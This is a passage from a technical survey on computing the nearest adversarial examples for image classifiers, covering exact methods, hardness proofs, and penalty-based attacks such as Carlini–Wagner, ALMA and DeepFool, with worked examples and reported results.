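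The nearest adversarial example need not lie on a straight line from the input to a training image of another class, although an earlier paper claimed that it always does. Suppose class A has one training image at (0, 0), class B has one at (2, 0), and the input is (0, 3), ignoring the box. The label changes where the first coordinate reaches 1, so the nearest adversarial example is (1, 3), at distance 1. The straight line towards (2, 0) reaches the boundary only at (1, 1.5), at distance 1.80.

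On MNIST, there are about 54,000 programs for each test image. Wang and colleagues skip most of them by using a lower bound. To get closer to x_j than to x_i, the input must at least reach the hyperplane halfway between them. If that hyperplane is farther away than the best adversarial example found so far, program j cannot improve the result. This leaves an average of 2.53 programs per image. For 100 test images, the exact ℓ2 distance averaged 1.491, and the computation took about three minutes in total. A gradient attack on a smoothed version of the classifier found examples that were 8% farther away on average, and moving straight towards a nearby image of another class found examples that were 24% farther away.

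Exact distances also give the exact robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a robust error of 27.06%. Wang and colleagues could only bound the robust error of a small convolutional network between 81.68% and 100%. However, the network had a lower error on unaltered images (1.07%, compared with 3.41%). On harder datasets such as CIFAR, nearest-neighbour classifiers are too inaccurate to compete with neural networks.

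The method becomes slow when several neighbours vote. With three neighbours and two classes, each program requires two chosen images of the other class to be closer than all but one image of the original class. If both classes have 6,000 training images, there are about 10^11 such choices, and the exponent grows with the number of neighbours. Wang and colleagues report average bounds of 2.183 and 3.786, instead of an exact distance, for nine neighbours on the digits 0 and 8.

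#### One tree and many trees

A decision tree compares one pixel with a threshold at each step and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. The comparisons on the way to a leaf confine each pixel to an interval, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box. To find the point in the box nearest to a given input, one moves each pixel that is outside its interval to the nearer end and leaves the others unchanged. This changes each pixel as little as possible, so the same point is nearest in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance.

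For example, suppose a tree labels a two-pixel picture "contrast" if x₁ ≥ 0.7 and x₂ ≤ 0.3, or if x₁ ≤ 0.2 and x₂ ≥ 0.8. From the flat picture (0.6, 0.4), the nearest point of the first box is (0.7, 0.3), at ℓ2 distance 0.141. The nearest point of the second box is (0.2, 0.8), at distance 0.566. A tree with 10,000 leaves needs at most 10,000 of these calculations.

Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. Each combination of leaves, one from every tree, can produce a separate box, so 100 trees with four leaves each can produce up to 4^100 (about 10^60) boxes. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph that finding the minimum distance for such ensembles is NP-hard.

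A reduction from 3-SAT shows why. For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", a tree with four leaves checks whether x₁ is at least ½, then whether x₂ is, then whether x₃ is below ½. It outputs 1 as soon as one check succeeds and 0 if all three fail. With one tree per clause, the outputs add up to the number of clauses exactly when the input, rounded to 0s and 1s, satisfies the formula. Finding one input that makes every tree output 1 is hard, even though each tree is trivial to search on its own.

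### Quadratic boundaries

Suppose the class changes when xᵀAx ≥ 1, where A is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The starting region is an ellipsoid centred at 0. The target region is everything outside the ellipsoid, so it is not convex and cannot be split into finitely many convex pieces. The search starts at the centre, again without a box.

Finding the minimum ℓ2 distance takes one eigenvalue computation. If λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of A, then xᵀAx ≤ λ_max‖x‖₂² for every x, with equality when x is a corresponding eigenvector. The minimum distance is therefore 1/√λ_max, the length of the ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis.

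In ℓ∞ distance, the same search is NP-hard. The function xᵀAx is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the cube of radius ε, where every coordinate is ε or −ε. The minimum distance is therefore 1/√S, where S is the largest value of sᵀAs over all vectors s with entries 1 and −1. For a graph with N vertices, choose A so that

xᵀAx = sum of (x_i − x_j)² over the edges + sum of x_i² over the vertices.

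The signs in s divide the vertices into two groups. An edge between the groups contributes 4, an edge within a group contributes 0, and the second sum is always N. So S = 4·MaxCut + N, and anyone who can compute the ℓ∞ distance can compute the maximum cut.

In ℓ1 distance, the ball has only 2N corners, and the largest diagonal entry of A gives the answer. For the triangle the results are:

| Distance | Quantity needed | Its value | Minimum distance |
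|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest diagonal entry of A | 3 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 |
| ℓ2 | largest eigenvalue of A | 4 | 1/2 |
| ℓ∞ | largest sᵀAs over sign vectors | 11 | 1/√11 ≈ 0.302 |

All three rows use the same non-convex target region and a convex distance, but only the ℓ∞ problem is hard for large graphs. So the difficulty depends on the combination of distance and region.

#### The S-lemma

The ℓ2 search can have a poor local minimum when the input is not at the centre. For the ellipse x₁²/4 + x₂² = 1 and the input (0, 0.1), the nearest boundary point is (0, 1), at distance 0.9, but (0, −1), at distance 1.1, is also a local minimum.

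The S-lemma, which Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971, makes an exact solution possible anyway. It concerns two quadratic functions p and q, where q is positive somewhere. If p(x) ≥ 0 wherever q(x) ≥ 0, then there is a number λ ≥ 0 such that p(x) − λq(x) ≥ 0 for every x. Here p is the squared distance from the input minus ε², and q is x₁²/4 + x₂² − 1, which is at least 0 in the target region. With ε = 0.9 and λ = 0.9,

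x₁² + (x₂ − 0.1)² − 0.81 = 0.775x₁² + 0.1(x₂ − 1)² + 0.9(x₁²/4 + x₂² − 1).

In the target region, no term on the right is negative, so every target point is at least 0.9 from the input.

The S-lemma guarantees a proof of this form for any quadratic boundary, even if neither region is convex. Finding the largest ε and a suitable λ is a convex problem, because a quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and this matrix depends linearly on λ and ε². Describing an ℓ∞ ball takes one quadratic inequality per coordinate, and the S-lemma does not hold in general for more than two quadratic functions.

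#### Approximate answers for ℓ∞

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives an efficient approximate method for quadratic scores in ℓ∞ distance. For a given radius ε, the method either finds an adversarial example within γε or proves that none exists within ε. The factor γ grows at most like √(log n), where n is the number of inputs. For 784 pixels, √(ln n) is about 2.6, but the bound on γ also includes an unspecified constant factor. For linear scores, γ is 1, so the method is exact.

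The square root appears because a quadratic form grows with the square of the distance. If an algorithm finds a change that achieves a quarter of the best possible value, doubling the change achieves the full value.

Awasthi and colleagues also show that requiring robustness makes quadratic classifiers harder to train. Without that requirement, an efficient algorithm can learn one from labelled examples. If the learned classifier must be robust at the full radius ε, the problem is computationally hard, even when a perfectly robust quadratic classifier exists. It remains hard if the classifier only has to be robust at radius ε/γ, as long as γ grows more slowly than a certain small power of log n.

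### Boundaries with little curvature

The S-lemma adds a multiple of the constraint to the squared distance. The same step can work for non-quadratic functions if they do not curve too much. Let g(δ) be the original class's score minus the target class's score at the input x + δ, so an adversarial example must satisfy g(δ) ≤ 0. Suppose g curves downward by at most M, meaning its second derivative along any straight line is at least −M.

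The function ½‖δ‖₂² has second derivative 1 along every line. The sum

½‖δ‖₂² + λg(δ)

therefore has second derivative at least 1 − λM, and it is convex whenever λ ≤ 1/M. An ordinary gradient method can then find its global minimum, δ_λ. This gives a lower bound on the distance, and sometimes the exact distance:

1. Every δ with g(δ) ≤ 0 satisfies ½‖δ‖² ≥ ½‖δ‖² + λg(δ), and the right-hand side is at least the minimum of the sum. So this minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance.
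2. If g(δ_λ) = 0, the minimum of the sum is ½‖δ_λ‖². The point δ_λ meets the constraint and matches the lower bound, so it is the nearest one.

This argument requires a strongly convex distance, one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The squared ℓ2 distance is strongly convex, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances are flat along some lines, even when squared, so they cannot compensate for any downward curvature in g.

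At the nearest point δ*, the gradient of the sum must be zero, so λ must equal ‖δ*‖ divided by the slope of g there. The method therefore finds the exact distance if the distance times M is less than the slope at the boundary. For the ellipse, g is 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂² at the altered input, M is 2, and the slope at (0, 1) is 2. The distance times M is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is less than 2, so the method succeeds. If we know only that M is at most 4, then λ cannot exceed ¼, and the best lower bound on the distance is 0.7 instead of 0.9.

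#### A fixed penalty during training

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses this condition to train networks. Adversarial training replaces training images with altered versions that have a high loss, but finding the worst alteration within a fixed radius is usually intractable. Sinha and colleagues fix a penalty γ instead of a radius, and maximise the loss minus γ times a squared distance such as ½‖δ‖². If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, this function is strongly concave for every γ above L, so gradient ascent converges quickly to the global maximum.

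The resulting change does at least as much damage as any change of the same size or smaller, so it solves the fixed-radius problem exactly for its own radius. However, the user doesn't choose that radius, and a penalty large enough to make the problem concave may allow only small changes, so Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is about as long as other kinds of adversarial training take.

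#### Exact distances for sigmoid networks

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, search for the exact ℓ2 distance. They compute a bound on the curvature from the network's weights, then find the best λ within the allowed range. The bound for deeper networks multiplies the norms of the layers and becomes loose as depth increases, so they also train networks with a penalty on the bound. The table shows results for MNIST networks with sigmoid activations and 1,024 units per hidden layer.

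| Weight layers | Exact distance found, ordinary training | Exact distance found, curvature penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24% | 44.17% | 98.77% | 98.30% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 22.59% | 98.52% | 97.60% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 19.53% | 98.22% | 95.24% |

These distances are measured to the point where the class with the second-highest score ties with the top class. A tie with another class may be closer. The search also ignores the limits on pixel values, so the nearest point may not be a valid image.

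For a fixed ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the same method found the worst possible change for every input of the three networks with the curvature penalty. The fixed-radius problem has the same condition, with the radius in place of the distance, so a small radius makes the condition easier to meet. The true distances are often larger than 0.5. On similar networks with a weaker penalty, the certified radii, which are lower bounds on the true distances, averaged between 0.85 and 1.08.

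#### Why ReLU networks do not qualify

A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear piece, but its slope can jump between pieces. A downward jump amounts to infinite downward curvature, so no finite M exists. For example, the two-pixel classifier's flat class leads by 0.5 − |x₁ − x₂|. Starting from a uniform grey image, the sum becomes ½‖δ‖² + λ(0.5 − |δ₁ − δ₂|). For every λ > 0, this sum has two separate minima, with a ridge between them where δ₁ = δ₂.

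Singla and Feizi suggest that smooth activation functions may be critical for strong guarantees, but smoothness alone does not make the search easy. The softplus function (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)) is smooth, and for β = 100 it exceeds the ReLU by at most 0.007. Replacing every ReLU in Soltanalian's clause-counting network with this function raises the output by at most 0.014 per clause and lowers it by at most 0.007. In that proof, the largest outputs for the two kinds of formula differ by at least 0.033 per clause, so they remain distinguishable and the problem is still NP-hard for smooth networks. Singla and Feizi's method also needs the curvature to be small compared with the slope at the boundary.

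### Counting the critical points

Another way to find the global minimum is to compute every point that could be one and pick the closest. At the nearest point of a smooth boundary, the line to the input is perpendicular to the boundary. Points with this property are the critical points of the distance, and they include all the local minima. For the ellipse and the input (0, 0.1), the four critical points are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (±1.999, −0.033), at distances 0.9, 1.1, 2.003 and 2.003.

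*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) applies this idea to networks that use a power function t^d in place of the ReLU. The scores are then polynomials, so the critical points solve a system of polynomial equations. The Euclidean distance degree is the number of critical points for a typical input, including those with complex coordinates. Complex points are included because the total is then the same for almost every input, whereas the number of real points varies. An ellipse has degree 4 and a circle has degree 2.

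For a network with one hidden layer and typical weights, the degree is

d·(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)),

where m is the number of inputs or the number of hidden units, whichever is smaller. With cubic activations, four inputs and four hidden units, this gives 3·(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 45.

With 784 inputs and at least as many hidden units, quadratic activations give 1,568 critical points, but cubic activations give about 3 × 10^236. The small quadratic count is consistent with the S-lemma, which makes that case solvable in polynomial time. A narrow hidden layer also keeps the count low. With 784 inputs but only three cubic hidden units, there are 21 critical points, because the scores depend on only three combinations of the pixels.

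Alexandr and colleagues find the critical points by homotopy continuation. This method starts from a simpler system of equations with known solutions, gradually changes it into the required system, and follows each solution along the way. On networks with eight-dimensional inputs, it took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per input for quadratic activations and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds for cubic ones. They had also planted an adversarial example near each of 80 inputs during training, and the method detected an adversarial example for all 80.

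The guarantee depends on finding every solution. Alexandr and colleagues warn that the software can lose valid solutions when many of the paths it follows diverge to infinity. If the nearest point is among the lost solutions, the reported distance is too large. The method must also follow the complex-valued solutions, although most of them are not candidates. In very wide networks with one hidden layer and n inputs, the expected number of real critical points grows at most like d^(n/2), while the total number grows like d^n.

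A high degree does not make a problem hard for other methods, although Alexandr and colleagues describe the degree as an intrinsic measure of how complex verification is. For example, suppose the target region is the set of inputs with w₁x₁⁴ + … + w_n x_n⁴ ≤ 1, where the weights w_i are positive. This region is convex, so a standard solver finds its nearest point efficiently, even though this degree is more than 10^374 for its boundary when n = 784 and the weights are typical.

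### Covering part of an image

A binarised network uses the sign function instead of the ReLU, so each hidden unit outputs 1 if its input is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) ask whether covering a rectangle of the image can change the label of such a network. The covered pixels can either each take their own value (non-uniform occlusion) or all take the same value c (uniform occlusion).

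They prove that the non-uniform problem is NP-complete, again using logical formulas. The rectangle covers the whole image, and the first layer turns each pixel into true or false by comparing it with 127.5. A unit for each clause computes the sign of q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + 2, where each literal value q is 1 or −1. Its output is −1 only if all three literals are false. A final unit outputs 1 only if every clause is true. Goyal and Dutta also prove that a simpler question is NP-complete, namely whether any input of 1s and −1s produces a given output.

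The uniform problem can be solved in polynomial time. For a fixed rectangle, the input of each first-layer unit is a linear function of c, so the unit switches at most once as c increases. If the first layer has N units, the switching values divide the possible values of c into at most N + 1 intervals. The later layers receive only the first layer's outputs, so the label cannot change inside an interval, and it is enough to run the network on one value of c from each interval.

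The published algorithm tests the switching values and one value below the smallest of them, which can miss an interval. For example, a unit with input 1 − c still outputs 1 at c = 1 and switches just above it, so testing c = 1 and c = 0.9 misses the change. Testing every switching value and a value inside every interval fixes this. With 200 first-layer units, this takes at most 401 runs per rectangle. A 5 × 5 rectangle has 576 positions in a 28 × 28 image, so testing all of them takes at most about 231,000 runs.

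The intervals also give the smallest uniform occlusion that changes the label. For a fixed rectangle, the distance from the original image is a convex function of c, so it is easy to minimise over each interval with a different label.

The search can be hard for some networks even with only one free value. Uniform occlusion of a ReLU network also leaves only c to choose, but later layers can create new switching points, and Bournez and colleagues' proof for deep networks with a single input shows that the problem is NP-hard.

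## Replacing the constraint with a penalty

The exact methods above depend on a special structure that ordinary trained networks lack. For these networks, most researchers use a general-purpose solver that starts at the original image and improves it in small steps. Each step should bring the image closer to success, but the condition "the label must be l" doesn't indicate which small changes do that. Every picture near the flat picture (0.6, 0.4) is also flat, so the slope of the label there is zero in every direction. At the boundary, the label jumps and has no slope.

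The label depends on scores that change gradually. Brightening the first pixel of that picture by 0.01 raises its contrast score from 0.20 to 0.21, although the label stays the same. A penalty method therefore replaces the label with a loss based on the scores, and minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the length of the change to the picture.

### The L-BFGS method

In the paper that first posed the problem, Szegedy and colleagues minimise

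c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

over all changes r that keep the pixels inside the box. Their solver is L-BFGS, which uses both the slope and the curvature of the objective. For a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, a full table of second derivatives would have over 20 billion entries, so L-BFGS estimates the curvature from its last few steps instead.

The right weight c isn't known in advance, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c, which multiplies the length of the change. When c is very large, the best change is no change at all, and as c falls, the result moves away from the original image until the label flips. The largest c that flips the label therefore gives the shortest change, although the paper describes a search for the smallest. Later attacks usually put the weight on the loss instead. This is the same problem divided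 by c, so the smallest weight that flips the label gives the shortest change.

This rule depends on the solver finding the global minimum each time. Suppose r₁ is the best change at one weight on the loss, and r₂ is the best at a larger weight. Adding the two inequalities that state their optimality shows that r₂'s loss is no higher than r₁'s. r₂ must then be at least as long as r₁, so raising the weight never shortens the change.

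Szegedy and colleagues claim that the method is exact for convex losses. This holds for cross-entropy with two classes, where the label flips at a fixed value of the loss, but it can fail with three. Suppose the target's score is always 0 and its rivals score 1 − r₁ and −r₂. Ignoring the box, the nearest point where the target at least ties is (1, 0), at distance 1. The cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(1−r₁) + e^(−r₂)), which is convex. But increasing r₂ also lowers it, so the method increases r₂ even though the second rival is already level with the target. At the first weight that succeeds, the method returns (1, 0.567), at distance 1.15. The linear digit classifiers in the 2013 paper have ten classes, so even their reported distances may be slightly too large.

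### The duality gap

For a network, the method can fail even with two classes and a perfect solver. Suppose the change is a single number δ between 0 and 2, and the attack succeeds when a loss g(δ) is at most 0. The loss starts at 1 and falls with slope −1, reaching 0 at δ = 1. From there it falls with slope −8, reaching −8 at δ = 2. The shortest successful change is 1. Minimising δ² + c·g(δ) gives:

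| Weight c | Best δ | Loss g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4/9 | 2/9 or 16/9 (a tie) | 7/9 or −56/9 |
| 0.45 | 1.8 | −6.4 |
| 0.5 or more | 2 | −8 |

At c = 4/9, the length of the resulting change jumps from 2/9, which fails, to 16/9, which is 78% longer than necessary. No weight gives a change between these two lengths. The steep slope beyond the boundary causes the jump, because lowering the loss still reduces the sum after the attack has succeeded.

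As in the search for sigmoid networks, the minimum of the sum is a lower bound on the squared distance. The largest such bound over all weights is the dual value of the problem, and the duality gap is the true minimum minus the dual value. Here the dual value is 32/81, or about 0.395, attained at c = 4/9. The true squared distance is 1, so the gap is about 0.605.

The gap is visible when each δ is plotted as the point (g(δ), δ²). For each weight, the minimum lies on the lower edge of the convex hull of these points, but the true answer, (0, 1), lies above that edge. At g = 0, the edge is the segment joining the points for δ = 2/9 and δ = 16/9, and its height there is 0.395. The curvature condition that makes the sum convex would close the gap, but it excludes sudden drops in slope like the one at δ = 1.

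### Exact penalties

Replacing g with max(g, 0) removes the problem, because going past the boundary no longer lowers the loss. The sum is then δ² + c(1 − δ) for δ between 0 and 1, and δ² for δ above 1. If c is below 2, the best change is δ = c/2, which falls short of the boundary at 1. If c is 2 or more, the best change is exactly 1.

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the true solution. To find that weight, let d(s) be the smallest value of the distance term among all inputs whose loss is at most s. A solver that accepts a loss of s instead of 0 saves d(0) − d(s) in distance and pays cs in penalty. The penalty is exact if the saving is never larger than the payment, which means that c must be at least the largest value of

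(d(0) − d(s)) / s

over all s > 0. In the example, d(s) = (1 − s)² for s up to 1, so the saving is 2s − s² and a weight of 2 is enough. The argument doesn't require convexity.

For a ReLU network, the margin between the target class and the highest-scoring other class gives an exact penalty of this kind whenever the box contains an adversarial example. The network has finitely many linear pieces, and we can divide them further so that the margin is also linear on each. In a piece that reaches the target region, we can remove a loss of s by changing the input by at most a constant times s. In any other piece, the loss stays above some positive value. In both cases, the reduction in distance per unit of loss is bounded, and the largest of these bounds is a sufficient penalty weight.

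An exact penalty needs the corner in max(g, 0), which is a sudden change of slope at the boundary, where the solver is supposed to stop. Squaring the clipped loss makes it smooth, but then the best change in the example is c/(1 + c), which is below 1 for every c. Even a weight of c = 99 gives a change of 0.99, and the attack still fails.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner put the weight c on the loss and claim that some c always makes the penalised problem match the original. The example with the duality gap disproves this for losses that continue below zero, but the claim holds for the loss they finally chose. That loss is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score, clipped at zero. Clipping at −κ instead, for some κ > 0, makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ.

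They chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random digit images. For each image, they ran 20 rounds of binary search on c, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size to each coordinate. The table shows their results for randomly chosen target labels. The average distances include only successful attacks, so a low average means little when the success rate is also low.

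| Loss | Average ℓ2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂: rival's lead in probability, clipped | 3.22 | 44% |
| f₃: rival's lead in probability, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄: target's shortfall from probability ½, clipped | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅: a logarithmic loss on the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆: rival's lead in score, clipped | 3.47 | 100% |
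| f₇: rival's lead in score, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

As printed, the formula for f₁ has the wrong sign, and the formula for f₅ takes the logarithm of a negative number.

The three losses with low success rates all use probabilities directly, and softmax makes a probability almost flat when the network is confident. With two classes and a rival leading by 14 in score, a small increase in the target's score raises its probability by less than a millionth as much. At a tie, the factor is ¼. A weight large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore so large near the boundary that the distance no longer affects the search. Carlini and Wagner measured average slopes of about 2^−20 at the original image and ½ at the closest adversarial example. For f₄, the average weight was about a million.

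They give the same explanation for cross-entropy and call it the worst of the seven losses, but it never failed in their table. The logarithm cancels the flatness, so the slope of cross-entropy is close to 1 when the rival leads by 14 and ½ at a tie. f₇ uses the smoothed lead, ln(1 + e^(lead)), which is what cross-entropy would be if the target's best rival were its only rival. The attack with f₇ gave an average distance of 3.53, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy, so part of the extra distance may come from pushing down rivals that were already losing, as in the three-class example.

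#### The box

Adam does not support box constraints, so Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and search over w. The distance is no longer convex in the search variable w, because the squared change of a pixel stays between 0 and 1 as w varies, and a function that is bounded on the whole real line can't be convex unless it is constant.

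The loss of convexity does little harm here. Each pixel value strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one w, and nearby values correspond to nearby w, so the substitution creates no new local minima inside the box. However, it slows changes to dark and bright pixels. The same small step in w changes a pixel at 0.01 about 1/25 as much as a pixel at 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner also tried two alternatives to the substitution. Clipping the pixels after every step gave an average distance of 3.41 for f₆, slightly better than the substitution's 3.47. Clipping inside the loss gave 4.11, because a pixel pushed far outside the box no longer affects the loss, so the solver has no signal to bring it back.

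### What a local solver finds

With an exact penalty and a perfect solver, every large enough weight c would give the same distance. But when Carlini and Wagner used the clipped lead on digits, the distances grew with c above 1, where the attack always succeeded. Below 0.1, it rarely succeeded. They attribute the growth to the first steps of the search, which reduce the loss without regard to distance when c is large.

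They therefore use the smallest successful weight. In 70% of cases, the distance it gave was within 5% of the best distance found at any weight, and in 98% it was within 30%. If the solver had always found the global minimum, the smallest successful weight would always have given the best distance, so whenever another weight gave a smaller one, the solver must have missed the global minimum at some weight.

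The one-input network with the score −x + 6·max(0, x − 1) shows how this can happen. The class changes when the score reaches 2, and the nearest point to x = 0 where it does is x = 1.6. If the distance term is x² and the loss is max(0, 2 − score), the penalty is exact for every weight c of 2 or more. But at x = 0 the score rises to the left, so a gradient method moves left. For weights below 4 it stops at x = −c/2, before the class changes, and for weights of 4 or more it returns x = −2.

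Random restarts can help. Carlini and Wagner draw new starting points from a ball centred on the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the one-input example, any start between 1 and 2 leads to the true minimum. In a network with thousands of inputs, no fixed number of restarts guarantees finding the true minimum. The penalised problem is also no easier than the original in theory. For the graph network, the global minimum of an exact penalty gives the minimum ℓ∞ distance, so computing that global minimum is NP-hard.

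### Adjusting the weight during the search

Running a full search for each weight is slow. An augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weight as it goes, and adds a curved term that narrows the duality gap. The standard version minimises

δ² + (max(0, μ + ρg)² − μ²) / (2ρ),

where μ is the current weight and ρ controls the curvature. After each minimisation, it replaces μ with max(0, μ + ρg), which is larger if the attack failed and smaller if it succeeded.

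In the example with the duality gap, with ρ = 100 and a starting value of μ = 1, the first minimum is δ = 0.990, which narrowly fails and raises μ to 1.98. The second is δ = 1.002, which succeeds. After that, the results alternate between the two sides of the boundary because the slope changes there, but they stay within 2% of the true answer. With the plain sum δ² + c·g, the closest successful result was 16/9.

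In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) found the textbook method too slow for this purpose. Their attack, ALMA, takes only one gradient step between updates of μ. This makes μ spike, so they average each new value with the earlier ones. On one digit image, the averaging reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

They compared it with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with APGD, a fixed-radius attack that they combined with bisection. The table gives median ℓ2 distances, averaged over three networks for each dataset, and the number of gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image.

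| Attack | Gradients | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, nine weights | 7,974 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 100 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| APGD with bisection | 5,321 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

On four networks that classify digits, the Carlini–Wagner attack had an average success rate of 40%, mostly because it found adversarial examples for 3% of the images on one specially trained network. Running it for ten times as many steps made almost no difference. ALMA succeeded on every image with 1,000 steps. Rony and colleagues did not compare the distances these attacks found with the exact minimum distances.

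### Solvers that keep the constraint

Liang and colleagues point out that penalty methods can return an input that violates the original constraint. Their method, PWCF, passes the constraint to PyGRANSO, a solver for constrained problems whose functions can have kinks. At each step, PyGRANSO replaces the problem with a quadratic program. It still uses a penalty function to choose its search direction, but it automatically reduces the weight on the distance when the constraint needs more weight.

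A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the box consists of 6,144 inequalities, which would slow the solver down. Liang and colleagues replace them with a single constraint, which requires the vector of pixel violations to have ℓ2 length 0. The combined constraint has a kink, but PyGRANSO can handle it. For ℓ∞ distance, they minimise an extra variable t and require every pixel to change by at most t, so that each step can use information about all the pixels, not only those that change most.

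Many attacks stop after a fixed number of steps. PWCF stops when both the constraint violation and an estimate of how far the point is from stationarity fall below a tolerance, usually 0.01. At a stationary point, no small permitted step would shorten the change to first order. If PWCF runs out of steps first, the user can decide from these two measurements whether to continue. The tolerance allows small violations, so the user still has to check the label of the result.

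The test can't distinguish a global minimum from a local one. In the one-input example, x = −2 passes it. To reduce the risk of settling on a local minimum, Liang and colleagues run 50 steps from each of ten random starts and continue only from the most promising one. In their experiments, PWCF was on average faster than FAB, Croce and Hein's shortest-change attack, except for ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10. For fixed-radius problems, PWCF was about ten times slower than APGD.

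### One margin problem per class

The choice of loss also matters when the radius is fixed and the attack needs no penalty weight. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), Alexander Robey proves that an attacker can replace the label with margins without changing the problem. The proof first appeared in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023).

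For each wrong class j, one maximises f_j(x + r) − f_y(x + r) over changes r within the radius, where y is the correct class, and then keeps the change with the largest result. If that result is positive, class j scores higher than class y, so the change is adversarial. If it is negative, class y scores higher than every other class throughout the ball, so no adversarial example exists there. This applies to any network, because the proof uses only the rule that the highest score determines the label.

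Cross-entropy gives no such guarantee. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The label is correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. At another input, the correct class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, so the label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy scores the first input higher, even though only the second is misclassified. In training, cross-entropy is a sound substitute for the error because it is an upper bound on it (up to a constant factor), so lowering it limits the error. An attacker raises the cross-entropy instead, which does not guarantee a misclassification.

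Robey and colleagues also give an example with a linear classifier. The scores are −x₂ for the correct class and −x₁ and x₁ for its rivals, and the input is (0, −1). Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.8, cross-entropy is largest at the change (0, 0.8), where the correct class still scores 0.2 higher than either rival. Raising x₁ helps one rival and lowering it helps the other, and cross-entropy counts both, so the change that maximises it leaves x₁ at 0. Maximising only the second rival's margin over the correct class gives the change (0.566, 0.566), which flips the label. The half-space formula gives a minimum distance of 0.707, but an attack that maximises cross-entropy succeeds only when the radius reaches 1.

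Their attack, BETA, runs an ordinary gradient method on each margin problem. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, its estimates of robust accuracy were between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points higher than those of AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. BETA therefore missed a few adversarial examples that AutoAttack found on every network, but it was about five times faster on average.

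Each margin problem is still non-concave for a neural network, and the theorem assumes that the solver finds its global maximum. With a local solver, the margin isn't always the better loss. In Liang and colleagues' tests, PWCF reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 to 68.20% with the margin loss, but only to 88.71% with cross-entropy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 4.7, APGD reduced accuracy to 42.44% with cross-entropy, but only to 44.06% with the margin loss. Combining the adversarial examples from both losses reduced accuracy to 40.86%, so the attack with each loss succeeded on some images where the attack with the other failed.

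## Gradient search and the points where it stops

A penalty method needs many runs or adjustments to find the right weight between loss and distance. Two other families of attack need no such weight. One replaces the decision boundary with a tangent plane and steps onto it. The other fixes a radius and increases the loss within it. Both rely on the gradients of the scores at the points they visit and can stop far from the nearest adversarial example.

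### Stepping onto the tangent plane

For a linear classifier without a box, the half-space formula gives the nearest adversarial example in one step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the same formula to a network by treating it as linear around the current point. With two classes and a score f whose sign decides the class, each step in ℓ2 distance is

x_new = x − f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

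Each DeepFool step moves to the point where f would reach 0 if its slope stayed the same. DeepFool then computes the slope there and repeats the step until the label changes. The steps often converge to the boundary itself, so the attack lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to one tangent plane for each other class and steps to the closest plane. For ℓ∞ distance, every pixel changes by |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₁, as in the linear case.

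On one CIFAR-10 network, the method changed images by an average of 2.3% of the image vector's length and took 1.1 seconds to compute each change. The L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believed that changes this small were close to the minimum, but they described their algorithm as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the minimum.

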